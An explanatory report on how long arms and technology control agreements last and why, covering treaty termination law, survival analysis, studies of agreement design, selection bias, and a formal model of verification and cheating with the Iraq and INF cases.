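# What predicts whether technology control agreements last or collapse

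## What counts as a control agreement, and what counts as its survival?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise never to build nuclear weapons, has been in force since 1970, and all but four nations take part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023). New START, which capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 after fifteen years, with no successor. That left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, as Secretary-General António Guterres warned in the United Nations' *As New Strategic Arms-Reduction Treaty Expires, Secretary-General Warns of Grave Moment*.

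A technology control agreement is an agreement between states to limit the development, possession, transfer or use of a technology, whether or not it is a treaty. States have made such agreements about warships, missiles, poison gas and nuclear materials, and some people now want them for artificial intelligence. Measuring how long these agreements last requires first deciding which ones to include and on what day each one ended.

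Most of the research concerns arms control, which limits weapons or military activity between potential enemies. *Enemies in Agreement*, by the political scientist Vaynman, uses Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 definition of arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. It counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. The count covers only written agreements, so it omits tacit restraint. It does include terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and demilitarised zones, which limit where soldiers may be rather than what technology they have. Arrangements among friendly suppliers to restrict exports are plainly technology controls, but they fit the 1961 definition badly. Arms control and technology control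 therefore overlap a great deal, but some arms control agreements don't limit technology, and some technology controls aren't arms control.

### The main kinds

The simplest kind of control agreement is a numerical limit. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Putin's Reckless Decision to "Suspend" New START*. A category ban goes further and prohibits a whole type of weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for poison gas, and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty did it for American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

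A non-proliferation bargain is unequal by design. Under the NPT, a few states keep nuclear weapons and the rest forgo them in return for help with civilian nuclear power from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also checks that their programmes stay peaceful. Export-control clubs, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, are groups of countries that make sensitive goods and agree on what they will not sell to outsiders. They matter most for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Finally, transparency measures oblige states to let each other see what they are doing. The Open Skies Treaty, for instance, lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. A pure transparency measure limits nothing, but states usually sign such measures alongside limits, and many agreements mix several kinds.

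### How parties check on each other

Verification is how parties check that others are complying. The simplest form is self-reporting, in which each state declares what it has and notifies the others of changes. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which need no help from the state being observed. On-site inspection puts foreign or international inspectors inside the monitored state. New START used all three. The parties exchanged data twice a year, promised not to hide from or interfere with each other's satellites, and could each make up to eighteen inspections a year.

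After New START's inspections and notifications stopped, the Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of American, German and Russian experts, judged that each side could probably still count the other's missiles, launchers and heavy bombers with fairly high confidence by national technical means, such as satellites. It also judged that each side would grow less confident over time that the other was keeping to the warhead limit, because a satellite can see a missile silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside.

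Vaynman writes that more intrusive checks are more likely to catch a violation, and to catch it sooner, but they cost more money and expose more information. Checks that reveal compliance may also reveal secrets that an adversary can exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who comes to count missiles, for example, may learn how to attack the base. In 1988 George Shultz, then US secretary of state, told colleagues that they would have to weigh how intrusive they wanted inspections in the Soviet Union to be against the effect on US security.

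### How an agreement ends

The cleanest exit is withdrawal, which lawyers also call denunciation; Helfer (2012) uses the terms interchangeably in *Terminating Treaties*. Withdrawal by one party ends a two-party treaty, but a treaty with thirty parties normally continues for the other twenty-nine. A state that suspends a treaty stops performing its obligations but remains a party and may resume. A treaty expires when its fixed term runs out, as New START's did. A treaty is replaced when the parties sign a new agreement on the same subject and the old one lapses, which is often a sign of health.

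A material breach is a serious violation that gives the other parties a right to respond but does not end the agreement by itself. The result can be hollow survival, in which an agreement stays legally in force while one or more important parties no longer keep it. New START spent its last three years in roughly this state. Russia, which was already refusing inspections, announced a suspension in February 2023 and stopped sending the required data and notifications. The US State Department (2025) calls the suspension legally invalid and therefore counts Russia as a violator of a treaty still in force. Russia said throughout that it would respect the numerical limits, but without verification nobody could be sure that its warhead numbers stayed within them.

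An agreement collapses if withdrawal, suspension, open breach, or expiry ends its restraint before its purpose is met and no successor replaces it.

### The legal rules

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets out the general rules on these questions (FCDO 1980). Four of its articles matter most here.

Article 54 lets a state leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 56 bars withdrawal from a treaty with no exit clause unless the parties demonstrably meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state leaving under either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. The drafters disagreed about which treaties imply such a right by their nature. Helfer recounts that Humphrey Waldock, who prepared one of the drafts, listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely.

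Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured side may then terminate or suspend. In a treaty with many parties, the others can terminate or suspend it only if they all agree, although a state specially affected by the breach may suspend it towards the offender. If the breach radically changes the position of every other party, any of them may also suspend the treaty for itself. This last rule suits arms control well, because when one state in a region secretly rearms, all its neighbours are less safe, and each can respond without waiting for a unanimous vote.

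Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances, and it is deliberately narrow. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach.

A state that uses these rules must notify the others and give its reasons, and they normally have at least three months to object. If the dispute continues, the usual remedy is a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding. The rules mostly determine who is in the right. Helfer notes that a state that tries to leave improperly and stops meeting its obligations is still a party, possibly in breach. The rules are therefore one reason an agreement can remain in force on paper after a member has stopped obeying it.

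### One treaty, four lifespans

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and combat helicopters from the Atlantic to the Urals, shows how much an agreement's measured survival depends on coding. The Netherlands keeps the treaty's official records, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* gives its entry into force as 9 November 1992, but its end is harder to date.

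Russia suspended the treaty in December 2007, arguing that a right to withdraw must include the lesser right to pause. The United States, Canada and Türkiye, among others, replied that the treaty had no provision for suspension. From November 2011 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands stopped sending Russia data and accepting its inspections, though they kept their obligations to everyone else. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and the United States suspended the treaty a month later. Sullivan (2023) announced the suspension in *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States' Suspension*, using the language of Article 62 to describe Russia's withdrawal and its war on Ukraine together as a fundamental change of circumstances. The invasion is the stronger half of that argument, since parties that agree to an exit clause foresee that one of them may use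 it. By December 2025, 26 of the 29 remaining parties had sent notices of suspension. Several governments said they chose suspension over withdrawal so that the treaty could resume. The database gives no end date for any of the suspensions.

| Rule for dating the end | End date | Recorded lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| A major party stops performing | December 2007 | 15 years |
| Others stop performing towards that party | November 2011 | 19 years |
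| A major party legally leaves | November 2023 | 31 years |
| The treaty ceases to exist in law | None yet | 34 years and running |

None of these is a mistake. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* dates the collapse to 2023, but also records that Russia kept supplying aggregate figures after 2007 and attended the treaty's consultative meetings until 2015. The most accurate description is probably hollow survival from 2007 and collapse in 2023, but a dataset with a single column for the end date can't record both.

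Replacement creates the reverse problem. New START replaced START I, which expired in 2009. Counting each treaty separately gives two agreements that lasted about fifteen years each, but the restraint they imposed lasted much longer, with a short gap in the middle.

### Measuring survival

To compare how long agreements last, researchers borrow a method that medicine uses to study how long patients live after treatment. Its basic quantity is the hazard, the chance that an agreement ends in a given period if it has survived until then. A survival curve plots the share of agreements that survive to each age. Some agreements have not ended when the study stops, so nobody knows how long they will last, a problem called censoring.

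A hypothetical study of ten invented agreements ends in 2026. Two of the agreements ended in their fifth year and one in its tenth. The other seven are still in force. Three of these are six, seven and eight years old, and four are more than twenty.

| Year of life | Agreements under observation | Ended that year | Hazard | Share surviving past that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
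| 10 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 64% |

Five agreements are under observation in year ten, because two have ended and the three young ones have not reached it yet. The young ones still count in year five, which they survived. Multiplying the 80% survival rate in year five by the 80% rate in year ten gives 64% survival through year ten. Simply counting the seven of ten still in force gives 70%, which is too high because three of them have not yet faced a tenth year. Dropping those three gives four out of seven, or 57%, but leaves out the fact that they got past year five. Averaging the lifespans of the three agreements that ended gives under seven years and leaves out the four that have lasted more than twenty.

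Now suppose one of the four old agreements is a case like the CFE Treaty, and a researcher decides that it really ended in its fifteenth year. The hazard that year is one in four, so this one coding decision lowers the survival curve from 64% to 48%. Studies of real agreements have more cases, but not thousands, so it is worth checking how they date the end of an agreement before trusting their conclusions about causes.

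The method also assumes that young agreements will face the same risks as older ones did at the same age. If those risks have grown since, the curve is too optimistic. With that caveat, researchers can estimate how a feature such as inspections or a fixed term changes the hazard. A hazard ratio of 0.5 for inspections would mean that agreements with inspections are half as likely to end in any given year as those without, other things being equal.

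Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) is a method for finding combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. The researcher scores each case on a few conditions, such as whether it had inspections or whether the parties were equally strong, and uses logic to remove the conditions that make no difference. QCA suits a few dozen cases and allows different combinations to lead to the same outcome, but rescoring a single case can change the answer.

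### Lasting, being kept and doing good

Survival analysis measures durability, which is only one desirable quality in an agreement. Two others are compliance, meaning the parties do what they promised, and effectiveness, meaning the agreement makes the world better than it would have been without it. An agreement can have any of the three without the others.

The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force, although the State Department's annual reports have raised concerns that Russia is not complying with it. Complying with an agreement can also require little change. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Cold War limits on nuclear forces rarely forced either side to change its plans much, though the talks kept open one of the few channels between the two governments. The CFE Treaty has collapsed, yet Graef calls it a great success. It contributed to the destruction of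 somewhere between 50,000 and more than 70,000 pieces of heavy equipment, and its collapse did not undo that destruction.

Effectiveness is the hardest of these to score, because people disagree about what the agreements are for. *The Purposes of Arms Control* separates three aims: disarmament (shrinking arsenals and the interests behind them), stability (limiting the weapons that reward striking first), and advantage (holding back dangerous rivals). The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 can be read as serving stability, because its limits on battleships and fortified bases made attack across the Pacific harder, and also as serving American and British advantage, because it held Japan to six-tenths of the strength allowed to either country.

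## What do the datasets show about how long agreements last?

Drawing a survival curve for control agreements requires a list of agreements with their start and end dates. Researchers have compiled at least three broad lists, and their totals differ widely. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. The Uppsala University working group behind the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* has built a database of 128 agreements since 1817. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists 48 agreements that states have proposed since 1945.

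The starting years probably explain little of the gap, because states signed few written arms control agreements before the twentieth century. Definitions matter more. Vaynman's broad definition includes demilitarised zones and peace terms imposed by victors. The Uppsala group finds little more than half as many agreements over almost the same period, which suggests that its definition is narrower. Kreps's list is mostly nuclear and includes failed proposals. Budlong (2021) found in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* that only 29 of the 48 items on that list had entered into force.

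A single researcher can reach several totals for one continent. In *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) studies agreements between rivals that limit conventional forces, such as tanks, warships and troops near a border. He counts 37 in Europe since 1919 if he lists the peace treaties after each world war separately, and 29 if he treats each war's treaties as one agreement. In another chapter he uses 19. Grouping also changes the number of collapses. If six peace treaties lapsed when the next war began, they would count as six collapses if listed separately and one if grouped.

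Nobody built these datasets mainly to measure how long agreements last. Kreps records when states signed each agreement and when it took effect, but not when it ended. Vaynman wants to explain why rivals sign agreements and how much monitoring they accept. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* includes a chart of the running total of treaty withdrawals. That total can only rise, and it will usually rise faster as more states join more treaties, so it can't show whether a typical member has become more likely to leave in a given year. Measuring that would require dividing each year's withdrawals by the number of memberships that could have ended that year.

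### Oversight in the Uppsala database

The Uppsala data are more informative about how states check one another. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues sorted the 128 agreements into four levels of oversight during a two-day workshop in April 2026. At the top level, an independent body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency has the right to check what states are doing. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. At the third, the parties can only raise concerns with one another, and at the fourth there is no oversight. Nearly 40% of the agreements are at the fourth level, more than at any other.

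States signed 17 new agreements with top-level verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. Tefera and colleagues think that such verification requires states to trust each other while also feeling vulnerable to each other, and that both conditions existed in the years around the end of the Cold War.

The rise and halt are probably real, but the top level includes agreements that don't meet its definition. Tefera and colleagues' examples include the SALT, INF and START agreements, which the United States and the Soviet Union checked themselves, without an independent body. They checked SALT by satellite and other national technical means, with no inspectors.

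These figures also count signings, so they don't directly measure survival. Tefera and colleagues argue that agreements without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse, but they don't compare lifespans. At least one prominent case doesn't fit their argument. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from the 1970s and has no verification, but it has outlived the INF Treaty, which had some of the strictest verification of its time.

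### Budlong's test of design against lifespan

Budlong, in a master's thesis at the University of Denver, tried to test directly whether an agreement's design affects how long it lasts. She took the 29 agreements on Kreps's list that had entered into force, recorded how many years each had lasted, and called an agreement "long" if it had lasted more than 24 years. She took the cut-off from a box plot, a diagram of how the values in a dataset are spread, in which agreements of 24 years or less fell at the low end.

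Next she scored each agreement one or zero on four features: whether it had a body or formal procedure for settling disputes, whether it had any means of verification, whether at least one party had nuclear weapons, and whether it provided for technology transfers. She then ran a qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) on these scores.

Budlong links long-lasting agreements to having a dispute body, a nuclear-armed party and no verification. She finds the lack of verification the most interesting. Seventeen of the 29 agreements had no verification, including two groups of nuclear exporters, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Zangger Committee, which had lasted 46 and 47 years by 2021. Budlong suggests that there may be an ideal level of verification, enough to give the parties confidence without threatening their sovereignty. But she says her method can't show that leaving out verification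 makes agreements last longer.

The result is weaker than that caveat implies, mainly because of how Budlong measured lifespan. She counted seven of the 29 agreements as short, but recorded none of them as having ended. They were too recent to have lasted more than 24 years. The Treaty of Bangkok, which created a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Southeast Asia, took effect in 1997 and so had lasted exactly 24 years when she wrote. Another of the seven, a test-ban negotiation listed as in force since 1997, shouldn't be included, because Budlong notes elsewhere that the comprehensive test ban has never taken effect. The study therefore compares old agreements with recent ones whose final lifespans are unknown. Survival analysis is designed to handle this problem, known as censoring.

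Budlong counts some agreements that ended early as long, because an agreement is treated as still in force if a later one absorbed or followed it. For example, the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze missile numbers for five years, counts as long. Counting a chain of treaties as one continuous restraint is defensible, but combined with the 24-year cut-off, it means that no agreement in the sample counts as short because it collapsed. The study therefore can't show what prevents early collapse.

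The method's formula also explains very little. In QCA notation a plus sign means "or", so the formula covers any agreement that has a dispute body, has no verification, or has a nuclear-armed party. That includes 28 of the 29 agreements. The only exception is Mongolia's nuclear-weapon-free status, which was 21 years old at the time.

Agreements without verification didn't do better in a simpler comparison either. The most common design in the sample had a nuclear-armed party and none of the other three features, and six of those nine agreements were long. The next most common had a nuclear-armed party, a dispute body and verification, and seven of those eight were long, though even this difference mostly reflects the agreements' ages.

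Budlong acknowledges other limits. A treaty that relies on satellites gets the same score for verification as one that puts inspectors inside missile bases. Only two agreements involved technology transfer, so one unusual case could reverse that finding. She also left out politics and technical change, which she says may matter a great deal. She doesn't measure compliance but cites a 2019 dissertation in which Andrew Reddie found a high risk of non-compliance both in agreements with no verification and in those with the most stringent inspections.

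### Lippert's study of Europe

Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, also used QCA, but his sample of 22 agreements, from the end of the First World War to the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine, includes some that clearly failed. He scored the success of each from zero to one, weighing how many years it had been in effect, whether states still implemented it, and whether the parties had gone to war with each other and why. He scored thirteen as full successes, four as complete failures and five as in between.

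Lippert compared these scores with four conditions:

- whether the parties included rival great powers
- whether the agreement capped a country's total forces or equipment
- whether it demilitarised a particular place, such as an island or a border strip
- how far the parties handed monitoring and enforcement to someone else, such as the United Nations, which he calls delegation

The method found three combinations that led to success and two that led to failure.

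| Outcome | Combination | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Delegation, no demilitarised place, no great-power rivalry | Western European Union (1954), Balkans (1996) |
| Success | Delegation, no national caps, no great-power rivalry | Cyprus, Transdniestria, Belfast, Western European Union |
| Success | Demilitarised place, great-power rivalry, no delegation, no national caps | Spitsbergen, Åland, Lausanne, Montreux |
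| Failure | National caps, great-power rivalry, no delegation, no demilitarised place | London naval treaties, Anglo-German naval treaty, INF, CFE |
| Failure | Demilitarised place, no delegation, no national caps, no great-power rivalry | Tartu (1920), Moscow (1940) |

No single condition was necessary for success or failure. The three success combinations account for about half of the success in the sample, and every agreement that fits them succeeded. The failure combinations account for about two-thirds of the failure, but some agreements that fit them did not fail.

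Three agreements scored the same on all four conditions but had different outcomes. The Kosovo (1999) and Georgia (2008) agreements succeeded by Lippert's measure, and the Minsk agreements failed when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Lippert attributes the difference to Russia seeing the loss of influence in Ukraine as a much greater threat than anything in the other two settlements. If so, the conditions leave out one of the most important factors, which is how badly a party wants what the agreement denies it.

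The most useful pattern for technology control is that agreements capping national forces or equipment succeeded less often than others. In the raw scores, three of the nine agreements with such caps were full successes, compared with ten of the thirteen without them. None of the five peacetime caps between rival great powers (the Washington and London naval treaties, the Anglo-German treaty, the INF Treaty and the CFE Treaty) was a full success. Ten of the 29 agreements on Lippert's longer list were still in force, and eight of those ten restrict military activity in a particular place rather than cap anyone's weapons. Such restrictions seem easier to maintain than caps on a rival's weapons.

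But the sample is small, and some of the combinations do little more than describe particular cases. The Tartu and Moscow agreements were both between Finland and Russia, so that row of the table may apply only to those two neighbours. The four agreements in the table that succeeded despite great-power rivalry all date from between the world wars.

The scores also depend heavily on judgement. Lippert gives the INF Treaty 0.6, which is closer to success than to failure, yet it appears in a combination that leads to failure because the other agreements in that group scored lower. He scored the agreements that followed the Second World War as a full success in 2024 but gave them only half marks in his 2025 dissertation. The 1923 Lausanne agreements get full marks although they lasted only until 1936, when the Montreux Convention replaced them and let Turkey fortify the Straits again. Because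 success depends partly on whether the parties went to war, an agreement can also score badly for a war that had little to do with its design.

Lippert's dissertation also examines delegation in 19 agreements in more detail. The total amount of authority that states handed over was only weakly related to success, but the involvement of outside states was strongly related to it. Eight of the nine agreements with outside states involved were full successes, compared with one of the ten without them. However, seven of those eight successes concerned a particular place, and such agreements did well in general, so the data can't separate the effect of having outside guarantors from the effect of the kind of agreement they guaranteed.

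### States choose their agreements

The same difficulty affects every comparison between design and lifespan, and it is clearest for verification. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification terms of 31 agreements in the Uppsala database from 0 to 100. The score combines six features, including the number of checking mechanisms, how much access inspectors have and whether inspections happen automatically. START I (59), New START (57), the INF Treaty (54) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (49) scored highest. START I and New START have expired, the INF Treaty ended in 2019, and the United States left the Iran deal in 2018. The Biological Weapons Convention (19), the Antarctic Treaty (17) and the Seabed Treaty (14), which bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor, scored near the bottom, and all three are still in force.

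States choose which agreements to sign and what to put in them partly based on how likely the agreement is to fail, so this pattern doesn't show that inspections cause agreements to fail. Vaynman argues that states expecting a rival to cheat will sign only if they get extensive monitoring, while states that mostly trust each other settle for light terms or skip the written agreement. Miars and colleagues also conclude that political conditions during the negotiations explain the unusual scores better than the danger of the weapons does. If that is right, the agreements with the toughest checks are also the ones between the parties most likely to fall out.

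The resulting comparison can be misleading. Suppose that inspections halve any agreement's risk of ending within twenty years, and that wary rivals include them in 90 of their 100 agreements while states that trust each other include them in 10 of their 100.

| | With inspections | Without inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Wary rivals | 36 of 90 end (40%) | 8 of 10 end (80%) |
| Trusting states | 1 of 10 ends (10%) | 18 of 90 end (20%) |
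| All agreements | 37 of 100 end (37%) | 26 of 100 end (26%) |

Inspected agreements end less often within each group but more often overall, because rivals signed nearly all of them and rivals' agreements end more often. A researcher who had only the bottom row would report that inspections make agreements end sooner. This is selection bias, and it could produce a correlation like the one Budlong reports even if verification only helped agreements last.

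Selection can also make agreements look more effective than they are. *Arms control agreements*, a University of Rochester thesis, compared states' military spending before and after they signed arms control treaties between 1816 and 1987. It found that spending was already falling shortly before the treaties, stayed restrained for about three years afterwards, and then returned to a pattern of build-up. A simple comparison may therefore credit a treaty with some restraint that began without it.

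Lists of signed agreements also leave out negotiations that failed because the parties couldn't agree on limits or inspections. Many of the agreements being negotiated would probably have been fragile, so the survival record of signed agreements is likely to be too optimistic a guide to a new proposal. Researchers sometimes exclude short-lived agreements as well. Lippert leaves out the 1918 Treaty of Brest-Litovsk between Germany and Russia, partly because it lasted less than a year. He has a reasonable case, since Germany's defeat ended the treaty, but excluding agreements because they were short-lived biases a study of success.

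Signed agreements can still fail at ratification. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant link between an agreement's design and the share of signatories that never ratify it. They suspect that domestic politics matters more.

### What a better test would need

A better study would start with pairs or groups of states that could have made an agreement, whether or not they did, and follow them year by year. Vaynman's dataset comes close. It was designed to explain when rivals sign agreements, so it is organised by pairs of states and includes cases in which no agreement resulted. It would still need data on when and how each agreement ended. The study would also have to count a treaty's collapse as one event, even though a treaty with 29 parties contains 406 pairs of states.

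The study would also need more than one end date for agreements like the CFE Treaty, to check whether its conclusions hold for each date. It should treat replacement as a separate outcome, so that a treaty replaced by a stronger one doesn't count as a collapse but the end of the original is still recorded. Verification would need a scale, perhaps like the one Miars and colleagues built, although they chose its weights themselves and other weights would change the ranking.

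Budlong and Lippert also describe each agreement only once, so their data don't capture later changes in its circumstances. A hazard model can include conditions that change from year to year, such as the balance of power, the government in office or the arrival of a new weapon. Data on the arrival of new weapons have improved. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) presents a dataset of when every state adopted each of 31 arms technologies, from small arms to ballistic missiles. Researchers could use it to test whether agreements become more likely to end after a party acquires a weapon that the terms don't cover.

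None of this removes selection bias by itself. To do that, a researcher has to compare agreements between similarly suspicious parties, or find agreements whose designs differ for reasons unrelated to how long the parties expected the agreements to last. Reconnaissance satellites may be one such reason, because they made some kinds of checking much easier for the superpowers whether or not relations were good. The example is imperfect, since satellites also helped each side find targets.

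The small number of cases is the hardest limit to overcome. The number of factors a survival analysis can test depends on how many agreements have ended, not on how many the dataset contains. A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have about ten endings for each factor tested. Sixteen of the 29 European agreements on Lippert's list are no longer valid, which is enough to test one factor, or possibly two.

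## Does verification make agreements last?

Because of selection bias, lifespan comparisons such as Budlong's can't show whether verification helps agreements last. Coe and Vaynman (2019) take another approach in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, using a formal model to work out what a state gains by cheating and how high the risk of detection must be to deter it.

Arms races leave both sides poorer, yet states seldom agree to stop them. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this can't fully explain the pattern, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. They built their model to explain why states so often refuse inspections.

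### A model of cheating

Two states bargain over a prize, such as influence over a disputed region, that is worth 1 in every period. One of them, the monitor, fears that the other, the arming state, will develop a new weapon. Each period has four steps:

1. The monitor either offers the arming state a share of the prize or takes costly action against it, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
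2. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. A refusal leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, the arming state decides whether to spend money on developing the weapon in secret. If the attempt fails, it can try again in the next period.
4. The monitor may find evidence of a failed attempt. A successful attempt doesn't stay secret, because the arming state reveals the weapon to demand a bigger share.

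In a deal, the arming state promises not to arm and gets a larger share in return. If the monitor catches it arming, the deal ends and both states do whatever they would have done without one. Coe and Vaynman prove that when the monitor has only its own satellites and spies, a deal can hold if and only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
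| δ | What a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects a period of secret arming that failed | To be found |
| S | Surplus: what the two states together save by having a deal | 4 |
| k | Cost of one period of secret arming | 0.2 |
| W | What the arming state can expect in total once it has the weapon | 18 |
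| V | What it can expect in total if the deal ends before it has the weapon | 2 |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which equals the value of getting the weapon times the chance of getting it, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the penalty, which equals the surplus times the chance of losing it. The arming state loses the surplus if it gets the weapon, because that ends the deal, or if it fails and the monitor notices the attempt.

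The values in this example are invented. A prize worth 1 in every period, discounted at 0.95, is worth 20 in total. Suppose that without a deal, an arms race would leave the monitoring state with 14 and the arming state with 2. The race would waste the other 4, which is the surplus a deal would save.

If secret arming has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the temptation is 0.95 × 0.1 × 16 − 0.2, or 1.32. The penalty is 0.95 × 4 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), where τ is the monitor's chance per period of spotting a failed attempt. The penalty reaches 1.32 when τ is about 28%, so the deal holds at or above that level. If arming has a 20% chance of succeeding, the temptation rises to 2.84 and τ must be at least about 68%.

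At either threshold, a state that kept cheating until it succeeded or the monitor caught it would have slightly more than a one-in-four chance of succeeding. Roughly, then, a deal holds if a foreign intelligence service would usually detect a weapons programme before it succeeded.

In the example, no level of detection is enough once the chance of success passes about 26% per period, because the weapon is too likely to be ready before the monitor can react. Coe and Vaynman rule out such cases by assuming that periods are short, so that λ is small. That assumption is reasonable for battleships and missiles, which take years to build, but less safe for any weapon that a state could finish before its rival could respond.

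In the model, nobody cheats on a deal that meets the condition, so the deal can break down only if one of the values changes. A new technique may make the weapon quicker to build (raising λ) or more decisive (raising W), or the monitor may come to mind an arms race less (lowering S). Even a small change of this kind can break an agreement whose checks barely meet the requirement. The monitoring a deal needs also depends on its terms. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a hidden weapon changes the balance of power less when its owner already has a hundred.

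### What inspectors learn

If satellites and spies can't detect cheating reliably enough, inspections can raise τ. But this brings in the transparency-security trade-off. Anything useful that inspectors learn, such as how few shells a country has in store or who guards its leader, makes conflict more attractive to the monitor, which may then prefer to attack or to start an arms race. A deal with inspections therefore has to meet a second condition as well:

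1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is what the monitor can expect from a conflict it starts while the other side is open to inspection. The terms from −k onwards are what the arming state can expect if it expels the inspectors and arms openly. The 1 is the current period's prize, and the right-hand side is the total value, 20 in the example. If the two states could together get more than 20 by breaking the deal, no division of the prize will keep both of them in it.

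To see how the limits interact, suppose that satellites and spies alone give a 20% chance of detection and that inspections can raise it. Every ten percentage points that inspections add also shift some value in a conflict from the arming state to the monitor.

| Chance that a period of arming succeeds | Value shifted per ten points | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection the arming state can safely allow | Can a deal hold? |
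|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 28% | 100% | Yes |
| 20% | 0.10 | 72% | 100% | Yes |
| 20% | 0.25 | 77% | 60% | No |

In the bottom row, any inspections strict enough to deter cheating would reveal too much. The same inspections work in the top row, where the weapon is harder to build. The requirement also rises slightly as the trade-off gets worse (from 68% without inspections to 72% and 77%), because a monitor that expects to do better in a conflict will stay in the deal only for a larger share of the prize, which leaves less to reward the arming state.

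Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to depend on the technology and the country. A ban on making nuclear explosive material would need inspections at a few large plants, while a ban on turning it into bombs would need them at many military bases, because that work is small in scale and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Inspections also pose less of a security risk where a free press already reports on the armed forces and civilian companies own the relevant sites.

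A neutral inspector could remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying, but two-party agreements seldom use one. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements in the Uppsala database. The parties inspected each other directly in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements. They did so in about half of the mechanisms in agreements with more parties, and international bodies handled the rest. These bodies also carried out nine of the thirteen challenge inspections, which a state requests when it suspects a violation. This suggests that states value a neutral inspector most when one state accuses another. An inspector can only fill this role if it is actually neutral, and the one in Iraq was not.

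### Iraq and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself, drawing on Gregory Koblentz's work with captured recordings of Saddam's meetings. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. The agency that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors couldn't investigate the programmes without learning about his security. Nearly all the obstruction took place at sites connected to both. American officials generally took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

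The recordings are good evidence of Iraq's motives. Coe and Vaynman also claim that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. That is harder to support, because Iraq had deceived inspectors for years and planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. The United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam, so it may have wanted more than disarmament.

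The Cold War evidence comes from pairs of negotiations on similar subjects. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces but failed to agree. A few years later they negotiated SALT I, which limited missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had become good enough for each side to check the other without its help. The interwar naval treaties also needed no inspectors, because nobody could hide a battleship under construction.

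Satellites couldn't reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles covered by the INF Treaty. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would let Soviet inspectors see stealth technology and industrial processes.

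In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed inspections at only one production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Both sides now saw little security risk in inspections, and they signed the treaty.

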